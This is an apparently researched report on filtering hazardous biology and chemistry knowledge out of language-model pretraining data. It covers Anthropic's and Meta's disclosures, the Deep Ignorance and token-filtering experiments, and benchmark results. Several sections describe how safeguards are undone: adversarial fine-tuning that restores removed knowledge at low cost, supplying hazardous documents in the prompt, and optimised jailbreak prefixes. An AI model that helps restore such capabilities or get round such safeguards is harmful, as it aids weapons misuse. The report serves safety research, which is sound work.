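Classifiers also hinder legitimate science. In the same test, the share of harmless material wrongly blocked on some datasets, such as graduate-level biology questions, rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. But Anthropic can switch the classifiers off for people it trusts. By February 2026, one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 such exemptions, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Filtering doesn't allow exceptions, because the knowledge is missing for everyone. In *An off switch for dual-use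 knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason, and says that training separate frontier models for vetted and ordinary users would cost too much. It describes removable modules as an alternative, but no production Claude model includes them.

Classifiers protect against misuse only while they are running. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Pretraining filtering is complete once the model exists, so it can't be left off by accident after that. This is a reason to add filtering as a further layer of protection, though it does not show that filtering would be effective enough to justify its drawbacks.

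Wei limited his conclusion to chemical and biological weapons. He did not rule out filtering subjects with few legitimate uses, or filtering to reduce threats from AI systems themselves, for example by removing papers on how developers keep untrustworthy models under control. Chen and colleagues had similarly suggested removing papers that describe effective strategies for deception or sabotage by AI.

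### Replies to Wei

Wei's post included no test scores, model sizes or description of the filters. Kyle O'Brien, speaking for himself, welcomed the post but wanted more evidence before counting it for or against filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a filter with several stages, and how the loss of dangerous knowledge compared with the loss of neighbouring dual-use knowledge. He also asked whether the tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks written by experts, and whether Anthropic had run all these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

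O'Brien's most specific question was what Anthropic had used to replace the documents it removed. In his own experiments, replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge. If Anthropic used ordinary web text, or did not replace the documents, it could have overestimated how much filtering harms a model's knowledge of science. O'Brien also asked whether the company had tried to repair any damage with further training on safe data.

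O'Brien agreed that it would be hard to make naive filtering precise. But his team had reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's WMDP score to nearly chance without noticeably lowering its MMLU biology score. He took this to mean that a model can keep a college-level understanding of biology while losing dangerous abilities. That is a much better result than Anthropic's in August. It does not refute Wei, who was concerned about how useful far larger models would be to working scientists, and O'Brien acknowledged the limits of multiple-choice tests. He added that only developers of closed models are in a position to debate this trade-off, and suggested that they offer a filtered version to the public and an unfiltered one to registered scientists.

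Others in the same discussion tried to strengthen Wei's argument. One imagined a perfect filter that removed all the dangerous knowledge and nothing else. A model with a search tool could still find that knowledge and reason about it, so the developer would need to train the model not to do this or monitor its use. If those measures worked, the commenter argued, the filter would be unnecessary. This is a good argument against relying on a filter alone, but a weaker one against having a filter at all, because monitoring sometimes fails and some knowledge is harder for a model to find by searching than to recall from training.

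Another commenter noted that several of Wei's reasons were predictions about what would happen or what more research would have required. This commenter doubted that Anthropic had scaled up the August experiment and found it failed, and thought the company had more likely moved on to cheaper methods. Someone else suggested that more capable models might use what they still knew to infer what a filter had removed. That would explain why results might get worse with scale, but nobody in the discussion had data on it.

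Comparing matched models at several sizes would help settle the matter. One participant estimated that training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000, and Anthropic could easily afford many such runs. O'Brien said that a shortage of computing power had held up such a study at EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, another research group, and that he would be delighted if Anthropic published one. Some research connected with the company continued. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a January 2026 paper with an Anthropic affiliation, reports that filtering can work despite errors in the labels if the developer uses enough computing power for pretraining.

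### What Anthropic discloses about its released models

In August 2025, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic filtered hazardous knowledge out of its commercial models. A researcher quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) said that OpenAI and Anthropic "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". She blamed the companies' silence about their training data on competition and copyright worries.

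Anthropic's documents from that year did little to answer her. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the filtering of their training data only as "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification. Classification could equally mean removing weapons text, spam or badly written pages. The safeguards plan that Anthropic published the same month lists classifiers, monitoring, vetting of trusted users, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, threat intelligence and rapid response, but not data filtering.

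A commenter on Wei's post gave a fuller history without citing a source, saying that Anthropic removed some CBRN data from Opus 4 in the hope of keeping it below the threshold for the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). That threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain CBRN weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached it. In a trial reported in the system card, participants who used the model with its safeguards removed scored 63% on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, against 25% for those who had only the internet. The ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but close enough to be a concern. If the commenter is right, the filtering was not enough for Anthropic to avoid the stricter safeguards.

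The clearest disclosure came in February 2026, in a short note below the test results for Claude Opus 4.6 in the *Risk Report*. Anthropic wrote that its "deliberate removal of some training data" to reduce dangerous capabilities had somewhat hampered the model, but that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo this by fine-tuning.

So Anthropic did filter at least one released model. The note does not give the subjects, the amount of data, the method or a comparison with an unfiltered model, so it is a bare statement, the weakest grade of evidence. Data removal is also not among the safeguards listed for ASL-3 models in the same document, although Anthropic redacted one item. This fits Wei's account if Anthropic treats filtering as a minor extra and bases its case for safety on other measures.

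Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% on the VCT, where human experts averaged 22.1%, so a good deal of knowledge remained after whatever filtering Anthropic did. Without a matched unfiltered model, it is impossible to know how much filtering lowered the score.

Later summaries are less informative than the February note. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in much the same general terms as for Opus 4, and does not mention removing weapons text. It treats all three models as able to significantly help someone with a basic technical background produce known chemical or biological weapons. The "automated filters" it mentions for these models screen requests and answers, not training data.

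For Opus 5.5, Anthropic uses broader safeguards that also limit access to biology research capabilities with both good and harmful uses. The classifiers therefore now cause some of the loss to science that Wei wanted to avoid.

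## Deep Ignorance and token-level filtering: experiments with models trained from scratch

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published enough about their filters for anyone else to repeat the work. O'Brien and colleagues, of EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published their code, their filter settings and 18 trained models. Filtering reduced their models' accuracy on hazardous biology to about chance in one question format and removed roughly half of the above-chance accuracy in another. The effect persisted through 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, published in early 2026, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered single tokens instead of whole documents and estimated a far larger effect. Both teams worked with small models and tested them on the same subject they had filtered, which probably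 explains much of the gap between their results and those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The models and the filters

Each *Deep Ignorance* model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. One run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and the computing contract for all the pretraining cost $476,000. The models had the same architecture and amount of training text, but the team seems to have trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences between them may be due to chance.

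To build the word list, the team had a language model pick technical terms out of papers that specialists had linked to hazards. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its uses were in those papers rather than in general biology papers. The list was still broad. A random sample includes several groups of viruses, but also "inactivated vaccine", "memory B cells" and Taq DNA polymerase, an enzyme molecular biologists use routinely.

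A classifier fine-tuned from ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, checked the flagged documents. It scored each document in chunks, and one high-scoring chunk was enough to remove the whole document.

O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on two filters:

- The strong filter used only the word list. It removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents.
- The weak filter treated the pretraining data in the same way, but ModernBERT reviewed the flagged midtraining documents, and the team removed only 4.96% of them all. Documents that ModernBERT had cleared filled the gap.

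The often-quoted figure for filtering, 0.83% of training compute, applies to a third version, which used both stages on all the data. The weak filter used 0.61%. About two-thirds of the 0.83% went to a large language model that wrote and labelled examples for the classifier. A developer does this only once, and it takes the same compute whatever the size of the model being trained, so the percentage should be lower for a larger commercial model.

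### What the filtered models knew

Deep Ignorance measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions in two formats. One was multiple choice with the guessable questions removed. The other was cloze, in which the researchers computed the probability the model gave each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice. Random guessing scores 25% in both.

For general ability they used MMLU, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation). The scores, in percent, were:

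| Filter | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Strong: word list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| Weak: classifier added in midtraining | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Classifier added in both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |

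In the cloze format, the model trained with the strong filter scored no higher than chance, and the one trained with the weak filter had a retained score of 0.16. In multiple choice, the retained scores were 0.58 with the strong filter and 0.50 with the weak one. It is therefore accurate to describe these models as scoring near chance only in the cloze format.

The remaining multiple-choice score may not be knowledge, however. The team had used three larger language models to find the guessable questions, and it reports how often each of them picked the right answer without seeing the question. From those figures one can work out that the three would still get between 27% and 34% of the remaining questions right from the options alone. A filtered model that scores 34% may therefore know very little of the subject. (It is a much smaller model, and probably worse at exploiting such clues, so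 this doesn't settle the matter.)

The filter might also have made the models bad at multiple choice by removing too much exam-like text. To check, the team trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on a further 98,764 multiple-choice documents, screened with the word list. Both gained about two points on WMDP biology and the gap between them stayed the same, which suggests that the filtered model scores lower because it knows less about the subject, not because it is unfamiliar with the format.

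Scores on general benchmarks barely moved. MMLU fell by 1.7 points under the strong filter and by 0.1 under the weak one. The apparent seven-point gain on LAMBADA is probably noise, because the team reports 47.1% for the unfiltered model in one place and 51.9% in another.

The team tested harmless biology knowledge with MMLU's high-school and college biology questions and found only minor effects. It left out virology and medical genetics to avoid overlap with WMDP, so the experiment can't show how much legitimate virology the models lost. The loss could be considerable, because the word list flags vaccine terms.

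A more precise filter, which used ModernBERT to screen flagged documents in both stages of training, did almost as well as the less precise one, with a cloze score of only 25.7%. A developer worried about losing useful science could probably restore much of the flagged text and keep most of the effect, at least on this test.

### Circuit breaking as a comparison

A developer could instead try to suppress the knowledge after the model is trained. Deep Ignorance compared filtering with circuit breaking, which earlier work had found to be the most durable method of this kind. Circuit breaking trains small add-on modules inside the model to push its internal activity in an unrelated direction when it processes hazardous text, while leaving its activity on harmless text unchanged. This should prevent the model from recalling the hazardous knowledge. The paper also tested a version with latent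 adversarial training, in which an automated adversary disturbs the model's internal activity to draw out the knowledge while the safeguard is trained to resist it.

Circuit breaking and filtering performed about equally well on the models as released. Circuit breaking gave lower WMDP scores on multiple-choice questions, while filtering gave lower scores on cloze questions. Results were also mixed for prompt-based attacks. Circuit breaking better resisted prompts containing 16 worked examples, but filtering was more resistant on average to a prompt prefix automatically optimised to elicit correct answers.

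The difference appeared with further training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, without targeting biology, quickly undid circuit breaking but did not undo the filtering. Companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models, so they could remove the circuit breaking without meaning to or noticing.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

For the adversarial test, the team fine-tuned the models on the hazard-related papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. Earlier studies of comparable attacks used at most 3,000 steps, and most used far fewer. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed clearly below those of the unfiltered model. The team reports that filtering outperformed circuit breaking by more than an order of magnitude.

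This test was demanding in one respect because the attack used the same papers that had defined the filter's target, and the WMDP questions came partly from those papers. An attacker would rarely have material so well matched to the knowledge the model lacks.

The attack was cheap in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or roughly $100 at an illustrative $3 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand. They see the data as the bigger obstacle. Li and colleagues had spent over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and questions, which are only a harmless proxy, and good training material on real hazards might be harder to assemble. O'Brien's team did not test how the effort put into such a dataset affects the attack, so this part of the argument is conjecture.

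### What filtering did not stop

To measure how well the models could use hazardous information in a prompt, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazard-related papers, then asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, while models with circuit breaking answered badly even then. The two methods therefore cover different weaknesses, and models with both resisted the widest range of attacks. But when the team fine-tuned a model and also supplied the abstract, every defence failed, including the combinations.

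O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filtered model's ability to use supplied documents could be an advantage when the weights are closed. A developer could keep dual-use science out of the weights but let trusted users connect the model to a database that contains it.

Deep Ignorance also tried teaching the models false information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the hazard-related papers in two ways, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one that replaced the content with garbled high-school cell biology. The team mixed these documents into midtraining. On multiple-choice questions, the models relearned the subject slightly more slowly during fine-tuning. On most other measures, the false documents made no difference or raised the hazard scores. The team suspects that any biology-related text made the models better at guessing answers to biology questions, and that errors introduced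 separately in each document were too inconsistent to teach a coherent false belief.

These models are too small and weak to show whether a more capable one could work out what a filter had removed. The team trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test. It scored 52.8%, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size from Meta. The team's models were also not trained as chatbots, could not process images and did not use tools.

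### O'Brien's second thoughts

In an online post from autumn 2026, most likely late October, O'Brien wrote that his work on the paper might have painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering. The estimated date is based on the discussion under the post, which cites an October 24 Reuters report, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026), and refers to the release of that model's weights as due the following month.

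He did not withdraw any result. The paper had listed the same weaknesses, but he now thought it should have opened with them. In his view, filtering stops a model from learning something in pretraining, but that is not enough when an attacker has the weights. He worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution.

O'Brien most regretted a footnote that played down how much a model with a search tool would help an attacker. He now thought he had written it with the chatbots of summer 2025 in mind. He pointed out that he can write code himself but still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same logic, a model that can read hazardous papers and act on them could help an attacker far more than the papers alone. He expected aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improved. He urged developers of open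 models to invest in ways to stop a model from learning or reasoning about the hazardous subject at all.

The fine-tuning result shows whether an attacker can easily put the missing facts back into the weights, but an attacker may not need to do that if agents can work well from documents.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole text. Suppose a 1,000-word article on greenhouse farming has 30 words on a foodborne disease. Removing the article loses 970 harmless words, and keeping it leaves the 30 in the training data. Rathi and Radford's filter can act on the 30 words alone.

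The token-level filtering experiments used two methods. In loss masking, the model still reads the flagged tokens as context, but the training program ignores its predictions of them, so the model isn't trained to produce them. In removal, the program also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences coherent, but a model may learn something about the filtered subject from reading the flagged tokens. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

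Their models were too small to show any dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They tried to make the models ignorant of medicine while preserving their knowledge of everything else, including biology, the field closest to it. They counted clinical information, drugs, human physiology, virology and immunology as medicine, but not public health, psychology or non-medical genetics. Separating medicine from biology is harder than separating unrelated subjects such as weapons and cookery, and it resembles the separation a biosecurity filter has to make within virology.

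To label individual tokens, the researchers started with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can often interpret. They had Claude classify the features of Google's Gemma 2 9B as medical or non-medical, and it marked about 600 as medical. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. The whole phrase "insert the catheter" could then be labelled medical, not only its last word.

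Running this procedure over a full training corpus would have cost too much, so they used its labels to train a much smaller classifier. This classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for a larger one built on ModernBERT-Large. They had pretrained the smaller classifier's underlying model on educational web pages and medical papers, which seems to have mattered more than size.

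Their corpus shows why whole documents are a poor unit for filtering. About 77% of its documents contained at least one medical token. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were labeled medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical fragments in the documents it keeps.

To compare the methods, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters at a range of filtering thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of tokens. For the same loss of ability in medicine, token filtering consistently caused a smaller loss in biology.

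*Bergson* (2026), which describes software for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data, provides some independent support for the idea that a few tokens carry much of the knowledge. Bergson's developers fine-tuned the strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on hazard-related papers and estimated how much each token contributed to its biosecurity score. Leaving out the most influential 10% of tokens hurt the model's biosecurity performance about 21 times as much as leaving out a random 10%.

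### What token filtering did to the models

The largest models that Rathi and Radford trained on filtered data, which had 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not drop noticeably, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores.

Free answers showed a larger difference between the methods. Claude Sonnet 4 graded replies to common health questions, and token filtering made them at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, while document filtering had a milder effect. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food. The model with document filtering also blamed food, but named the wrong bacteria. The model with masked tokens put it down to bullying, peer pressure and social media. (These models could still learn to refuse medical questions.)

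Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so a developer who filters only the midtraining data would lose most of the benefit.

### How they calculate a 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford give their headline result as a compute slowdown. They start from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. When a developer trains larger models on more data, loss falls in a regular way, and on a graph with logarithmic scales the points lie close to a straight line. The calculation then takes four steps:

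1. Train a series of unfiltered models of increasing size and plot their loss on medical text against the compute used.
2. Train a filtered model and measure its loss on the same text.
3. Read off the line how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach that loss.
4. Divide the filtered model's compute by that amount.

slowdown = compute used for the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

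For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, token removal produced a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size, so the two researchers say filtering becomes more effective with scale.

Training text increased in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold difference in compute therefore corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in model size. The token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. After document filtering, the equivalent was about 330 million.

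The smallest unfiltered model in the series had 61 million parameters and used roughly 1/890 of the largest one's compute. A 7,000-fold slowdown is outside that range, so the figure must have been extrapolated. The exact number is unreliable, but the slowdown is clearly very large.

Slowdowns also sound more dramatic than the changes in loss behind them. If loss fell with compute to the power of 0.1 (a hypothetical value), a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a loss about 2.4 times as high, and a 30-fold slowdown to one about 1.4 times as high. Loss also overstates the effect of token filtering, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge for masking, because a model never trained to produce medical words will predict them very badly even where it could work out some of the medicine. The exam results and free answers are therefore important, and they also suggest that filtering works, but they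 can't be converted into a slowdown figure such as 7,000-fold.

### An independent test of tamper resistance

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models on medical papers until the models matched the unfiltered model's loss, and compared the results with RMU, the unlearning method from *The WMDP Benchmark*. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal took 13 times as much fine-tuning to undo as RMU, and document filtering took 1.5 times as much.

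*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) repeated this comparison at the Swiss university EPFL, again using medicine, with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. Token filtering was again more effective than document filtering, but by a smaller margin. At the largest size, the document-filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with the unfiltered model, and the token-filtered model needed 0.23 million. This advantage grew from 1.3-fold at the smallest size to 2.2-fold at the largest, so it might have been even larger at 1.8 billion parameters.

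These amounts are tiny compared with the roughly 20 billion tokens a model of that size trains on, and 0.23 million is only about 0.001% of that total. A very large slowdown in pretraining evidently doesn't mean an attacker needs a comparable amount of fine-tuning.

The contrast with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* comes mostly from what the researchers measured. Glarou and Jaggi counted tokens until the model predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered one did, and a model can get much of the way there by learning the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their model could answer specialist questions, which requires particular facts. The second measure is more relevant to a weapons filter, but it depends on having questions that reflect the hazard.

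Glarou and Jaggi then tested a stronger treatment. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered data, they took one step that adjusted the model to predict some of the removed medical documents worse. At the largest model size, the fine-tuning attack then needed 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as with document filtering alone, compared with three times as many at the smallest size. But that is still about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining, and when they continued the attack, the advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared. The treatment also somewhat reduced the model's performance in biology.

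*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies models that learn from biological sequences instead of prose. It reports that fine-tuning almost entirely restored what filtering had removed, and that this took more resources for larger models.

### Why these results look stronger than the developers' own

Part of the difference comes from how the results are reported. On the full set of multiple-choice WMDP biology questions, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% to 46% of above-chance accuracy. Anthropic's experiment removed 33% on WMDP. Those figures are not far apart, but the *Deep Ignorance* result looks much stronger because its unfiltered model scored higher to begin with, so a similar proportional reduction came to 12 or 13 points instead of three, and because its filtered models scored at chance in the cloze format.

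The open experiments also filtered more broadly than a company might want to. The strong filter in Deep Ignorance removed more than 8% of all documents, and Rathi and Radford tried to remove an entire field. Jerry Wei of Anthropic wrote that removing only information directly about weapons had small effects, but that is a much narrower filter. Broad filters work better but also remove more useful knowledge, and tests of school and college biology are poorly suited to measuring that loss for a company whose customers include virologists.

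The open experiments tested models on material close to what the filters were designed to remove. The *Deep Ignorance* filter was trained on the papers behind the WMDP questions, and Rathi and Radford defined medicine mainly by the topics in the exams they later used as tests. This is a reasonable way to find out whether filtering can work at all. OpenAI's null result for gpt-oss doesn't contradict either study, because it came from halving some biology data and testing subjects that the filter may hardly have affected.

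The effect of scale is harder to judge, because commercial models train on trillions of tokens, often in many languages, while the main corpus in *Deep Ignorance* was English only. More text means more copies of each fact for a filter to miss. In the one comparison Moonshot has published at this scale, which covered cyberattack skills, filtering lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the company's own test from 90.5% to 81%, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). But hacking draws heavily on general programming ability, so it may be harder to filter out than facts about pathogens.

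Rathi and Radford, however, found that filtering became more effective with every increase in model size they tried. They accept that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, and they call for experiments on models above 7 billion parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also says it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from less data, will need more extensive filtering.

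## What Meta, Google, Mistral and the Apertus project disclose

The experiments with small models show that a broad filter can remove a good deal of hazardous knowledge, but much of the filtering that developers describe for their released models has other purposes, such as protecting privacy or keeping out child-abuse material and pornography. Meta has described a pretraining filter related to biological and chemical weapons for its closed model Muse Spark. It did not explain what the filter removed, and the model still did about as well as its rivals on most tests of hazardous biology. The Swiss Apertus project publishes far more about its data but names no weapons filter in its description. It relies mostly on its models being too weak to help an attacker much.

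### Personal data, abuse material and weapons

Developers tend to describe all of these filters as safety measures, which makes them easy to confuse. A filter for toxic text detects insults and slurs, so it would not catch a paper on growing a virus. A filter for personal data might delete the author's email address from that paper but leave the laboratory methods in place.

In their 2024 paper on Llama 3, Meta's researchers describe removing websites likely to contain unsafe content or large amounts of personal information, sites Meta ranks as harmful under its standards, and known adult sites. "Unsafe" and "harmful" could include text about weapons, but blocking whole websites works much better for pornography than for weapons biology, which is scattered through journals and textbooks alongside ordinary science.

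Google's 2025 model card for Gemma 3 says that Google filtered the training data for child sexual abuse material at several stages, used automated methods to remove some personal and other sensitive data, and filtered further for quality and safety under its policies. Google also rated Gemma 3's CBRN knowledge as low, based on multiple-choice tests. That rating applies to the finished model and may reflect either filtering or just the model's small size.

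In its 2023 paper on Mistral 7B, Mistral discussed safety when the model is used. It offered a system prompt that limits the model's answers and showed that the model could classify harmful text. These descriptions apply only to the models named and don't show how the developers prepared the data for Llama 4, Gemma 4 or Mistral's newer models.

### Meta's claim about Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark on April 8, 2026 and kept its weights private, unlike those of its Llama models. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Meta has not disclosed the model's training data or methods.

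Meta mentioned filtering twice on the day it launched Muse Spark. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says that strong refusals on subjects such as biological and chemical weapons were "enabled by pretraining data filtering, safety-focused post-training, and system-level guardrails". *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says that protections begin with "filtering the data the model learns from". Neither text gives the filter's method, the amount of data removed or any measurement of its effect. The second covers protections in general, including those against violence and child-safety violations, and much of the filtering it mentions may be unrelated to weapons.

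Meta credits refusals to three measures at once, including a data filter, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the filter contributed. Refusals are an odd result to credit to a filter, since *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, classes filtering as a way to limit what a model knows or can do.

Meta gives a much longer account of its precautions in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026. The chapter on chemistry and biology covers refusals, resistance to jailbreaks, ways to deter persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of users, but it does not describe a pretraining filter. Meta says it withholds the full list of safeguards to avoid weakening them, so it may have used a filter without disclosing it. There is less reason to keep a filter secret than the other safeguards. An attacker who learned what the filter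 had removed could not restore it to the weights of a closed model, though the information might help them choose documents to put in a prompt.

### A "high risk" model, filter included

Meta rates Muse Spark's risk in chemistry and biology as "high" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" with them in place. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) defines a high-risk model as one whose capabilities could substantially contribute to one of the company's catastrophe scenarios. For the first Muse Spark, Meta concentrated on whether the model could help people with low or moderate skills obtain weapons of limited impact, or help skilled groups obtain weapons as harmful as known agents. It put off a full assessment of whether the model could help experts develop new agents.

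If Meta filtered weapons material out of the pretraining data, Muse Spark's "high risk" rating "before safeguards" describes the model after that filtering. Meta tested a version without alignment training wherever refusals would have distorted the results, but that version would still have been pretrained on the filtered data. Any such filter was therefore not enough to keep Muse Spark below the "high risk" threshold.

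Meta reports these scores, in percent. The first three tests are question sets from SecureBio.

| | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 49.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 | 26.1 |
| Human pathogens | 55.7 | 63.0 | 64.3 | 44.9 |
| Molecular biology | 54.4 | 51.9 | 48.0 | 41.2 |
| WMDP biology | 88.4 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 85.9 |
| WMDP chemistry | 85.6 | 81.0 | 85.6 | 77.1 |
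| ProtocolQA | 87.3 | 77.5 | 89.9 | 64.7 |

(Meta dropped refusals before scoring and counted only the ProtocolQA questions that a model attempted. It left Claude Opus 4.6 out of these comparisons because that model refused too often.)

Muse Spark and GPT-5.4 score almost the same on WMDP biology and the VCT. The 0.3-point gap on WMDP biology amounts to about four of the 1,273 questions. Muse Spark's VCT score is more than twice the human experts' average, so the model evidently has a lot of virology knowledge.

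### Why high scores do not prove the filter useless

Meta has not published scores for a matched unfiltered model, so we can't tell whether Muse Spark would have scored, say, 89% or 95% on WMDP biology without the filter. GPT-5.4 is not a valid substitute for that missing model, just as o4-mini is not one for an unfiltered gpt-oss.

The filter may also have targeted a much narrower body of text than the tests cover. Suppose an unfiltered model would score 90% on a four-option test, and 5% of the questions depend on text that the filter removes. If the filter works perfectly and the model can only guess at those questions, its score becomes:

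0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 25 = 86.75

The filter would have removed everything it targeted, yet the total score would have fallen by just over three points. The four models in the table differ by more than that on WMDP biology. The affected share could be even smaller than 5%, because Li and colleagues kept the most sensitive questions out of the public test.

WMDP biology has also become a poor way to tell strong models apart. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2025, scores only 2.5 points below Muse Spark on it but more than 23 points below on the VCT. Meta thinks frontier models have largely saturated WMDP.

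A narrow filtering target is a less convincing explanation for the high VCT score. SecureBio has labelled the questions it thinks a model should refuse, on subjects such as producing dangerous pathogens or making them more transmissible. They include 63 of the 101 text-only VCT questions and 87 of the 100 questions on human pathogens, so a filter aimed at that material should noticeably lower both scores.

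Muse Spark's scores show a faint sign of such an effect on human pathogens. It scores higher than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in molecular biology but seven to nine points lower on the pathogens test, which has the largest share of sensitive questions. A filter on pathogen research could produce that pattern, but so could chance, since a score on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points. Muse Spark also isn't behind the other two models on the VCT, where most of the text-only questions are sensitive too.

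Later versions closed most of the gap. Muse Spark Contemplating, which is built on Muse Spark and has several copies of the model work on a problem together, scored 60.9% on human pathogens and 51.9% on VCT, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026). Its ProtocolQA score rose from 87.3% to 93.7%. Meta attributes the improvement to extra reasoning when the model answers. If so, these tests measure reasoning as well as stored facts, and a capable model may be able to make up for some of the knowledge a filter removed.

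Muse Spark 1.1, released in July 2026, scored 61.9% on human pathogens, 52.0% on the VCT and 89.0% on WMDP biology. Meta kept the "high risk" rating before safeguards for both later models. Meta again describes refusals, deterrence and monitoring in its summary of the safeguards for Muse Spark 1.1.

### The restricted weapons tests

Meta's most direct evidence comes from tests it keeps private. With Faculty, a British AI company, it wrote 44 tasks based on the bottlenecks that would normally stop an attacker. It ran them on an isolated computing cluster, without giving the models web access or other tools. Meta calls a model's answers to a task at least "possibly enabling" if they earn, on average, half the points on a marking scheme written by experts.

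Muse Spark reached that mark on 10 of 15 chemical tasks and 8 of 16 biological ones. The best of three unnamed open-weight models reached it on 8 chemical and 9 biological tasks. (Meta's text gives Muse Spark 53% on the biological tasks, but its figure shows 8 of 16 and its scorecard lists 50%.) Each model reached the mark on 12 of 13 non-scientific tasks, which a filter on weapons science would hardly affect.

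These results are stronger evidence against the filter than the public scores, because the tasks are much closer to the hazard. If the filter had removed most of the knowledge the tasks require, Muse Spark should have done much worse than a strong open model, unless that model's developer had also filtered its data. The comparison is rough, though, because a difference of one or two tasks means little with totals this small, and the unnamed open model graded all the answers, including its own. Meta also found that experts disagreed about the design of the tasks and about what score would amount to real help. It asked other specialists to review some of Muse Spark's answers, and they agreed that the model could lower barriers for attackers if Meta released it without safeguards.

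The safeguard Meta did measure is refusal. Its deployed assistant, Meta AI, refused 98.0% of the harmful prompts in a 501-prompt version of BioTIER, compared with 74.7% for GPT-5.4, 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and far less for the two Chinese models Meta tested. Meta AI also refused 86.7% of the VCT questions that SecureBio had marked for refusal, while GPT-5.4 refused 8.6%, although the two models have almost the same virology score. Refusal training and product-level screening can explain that difference without any filtering of training data.

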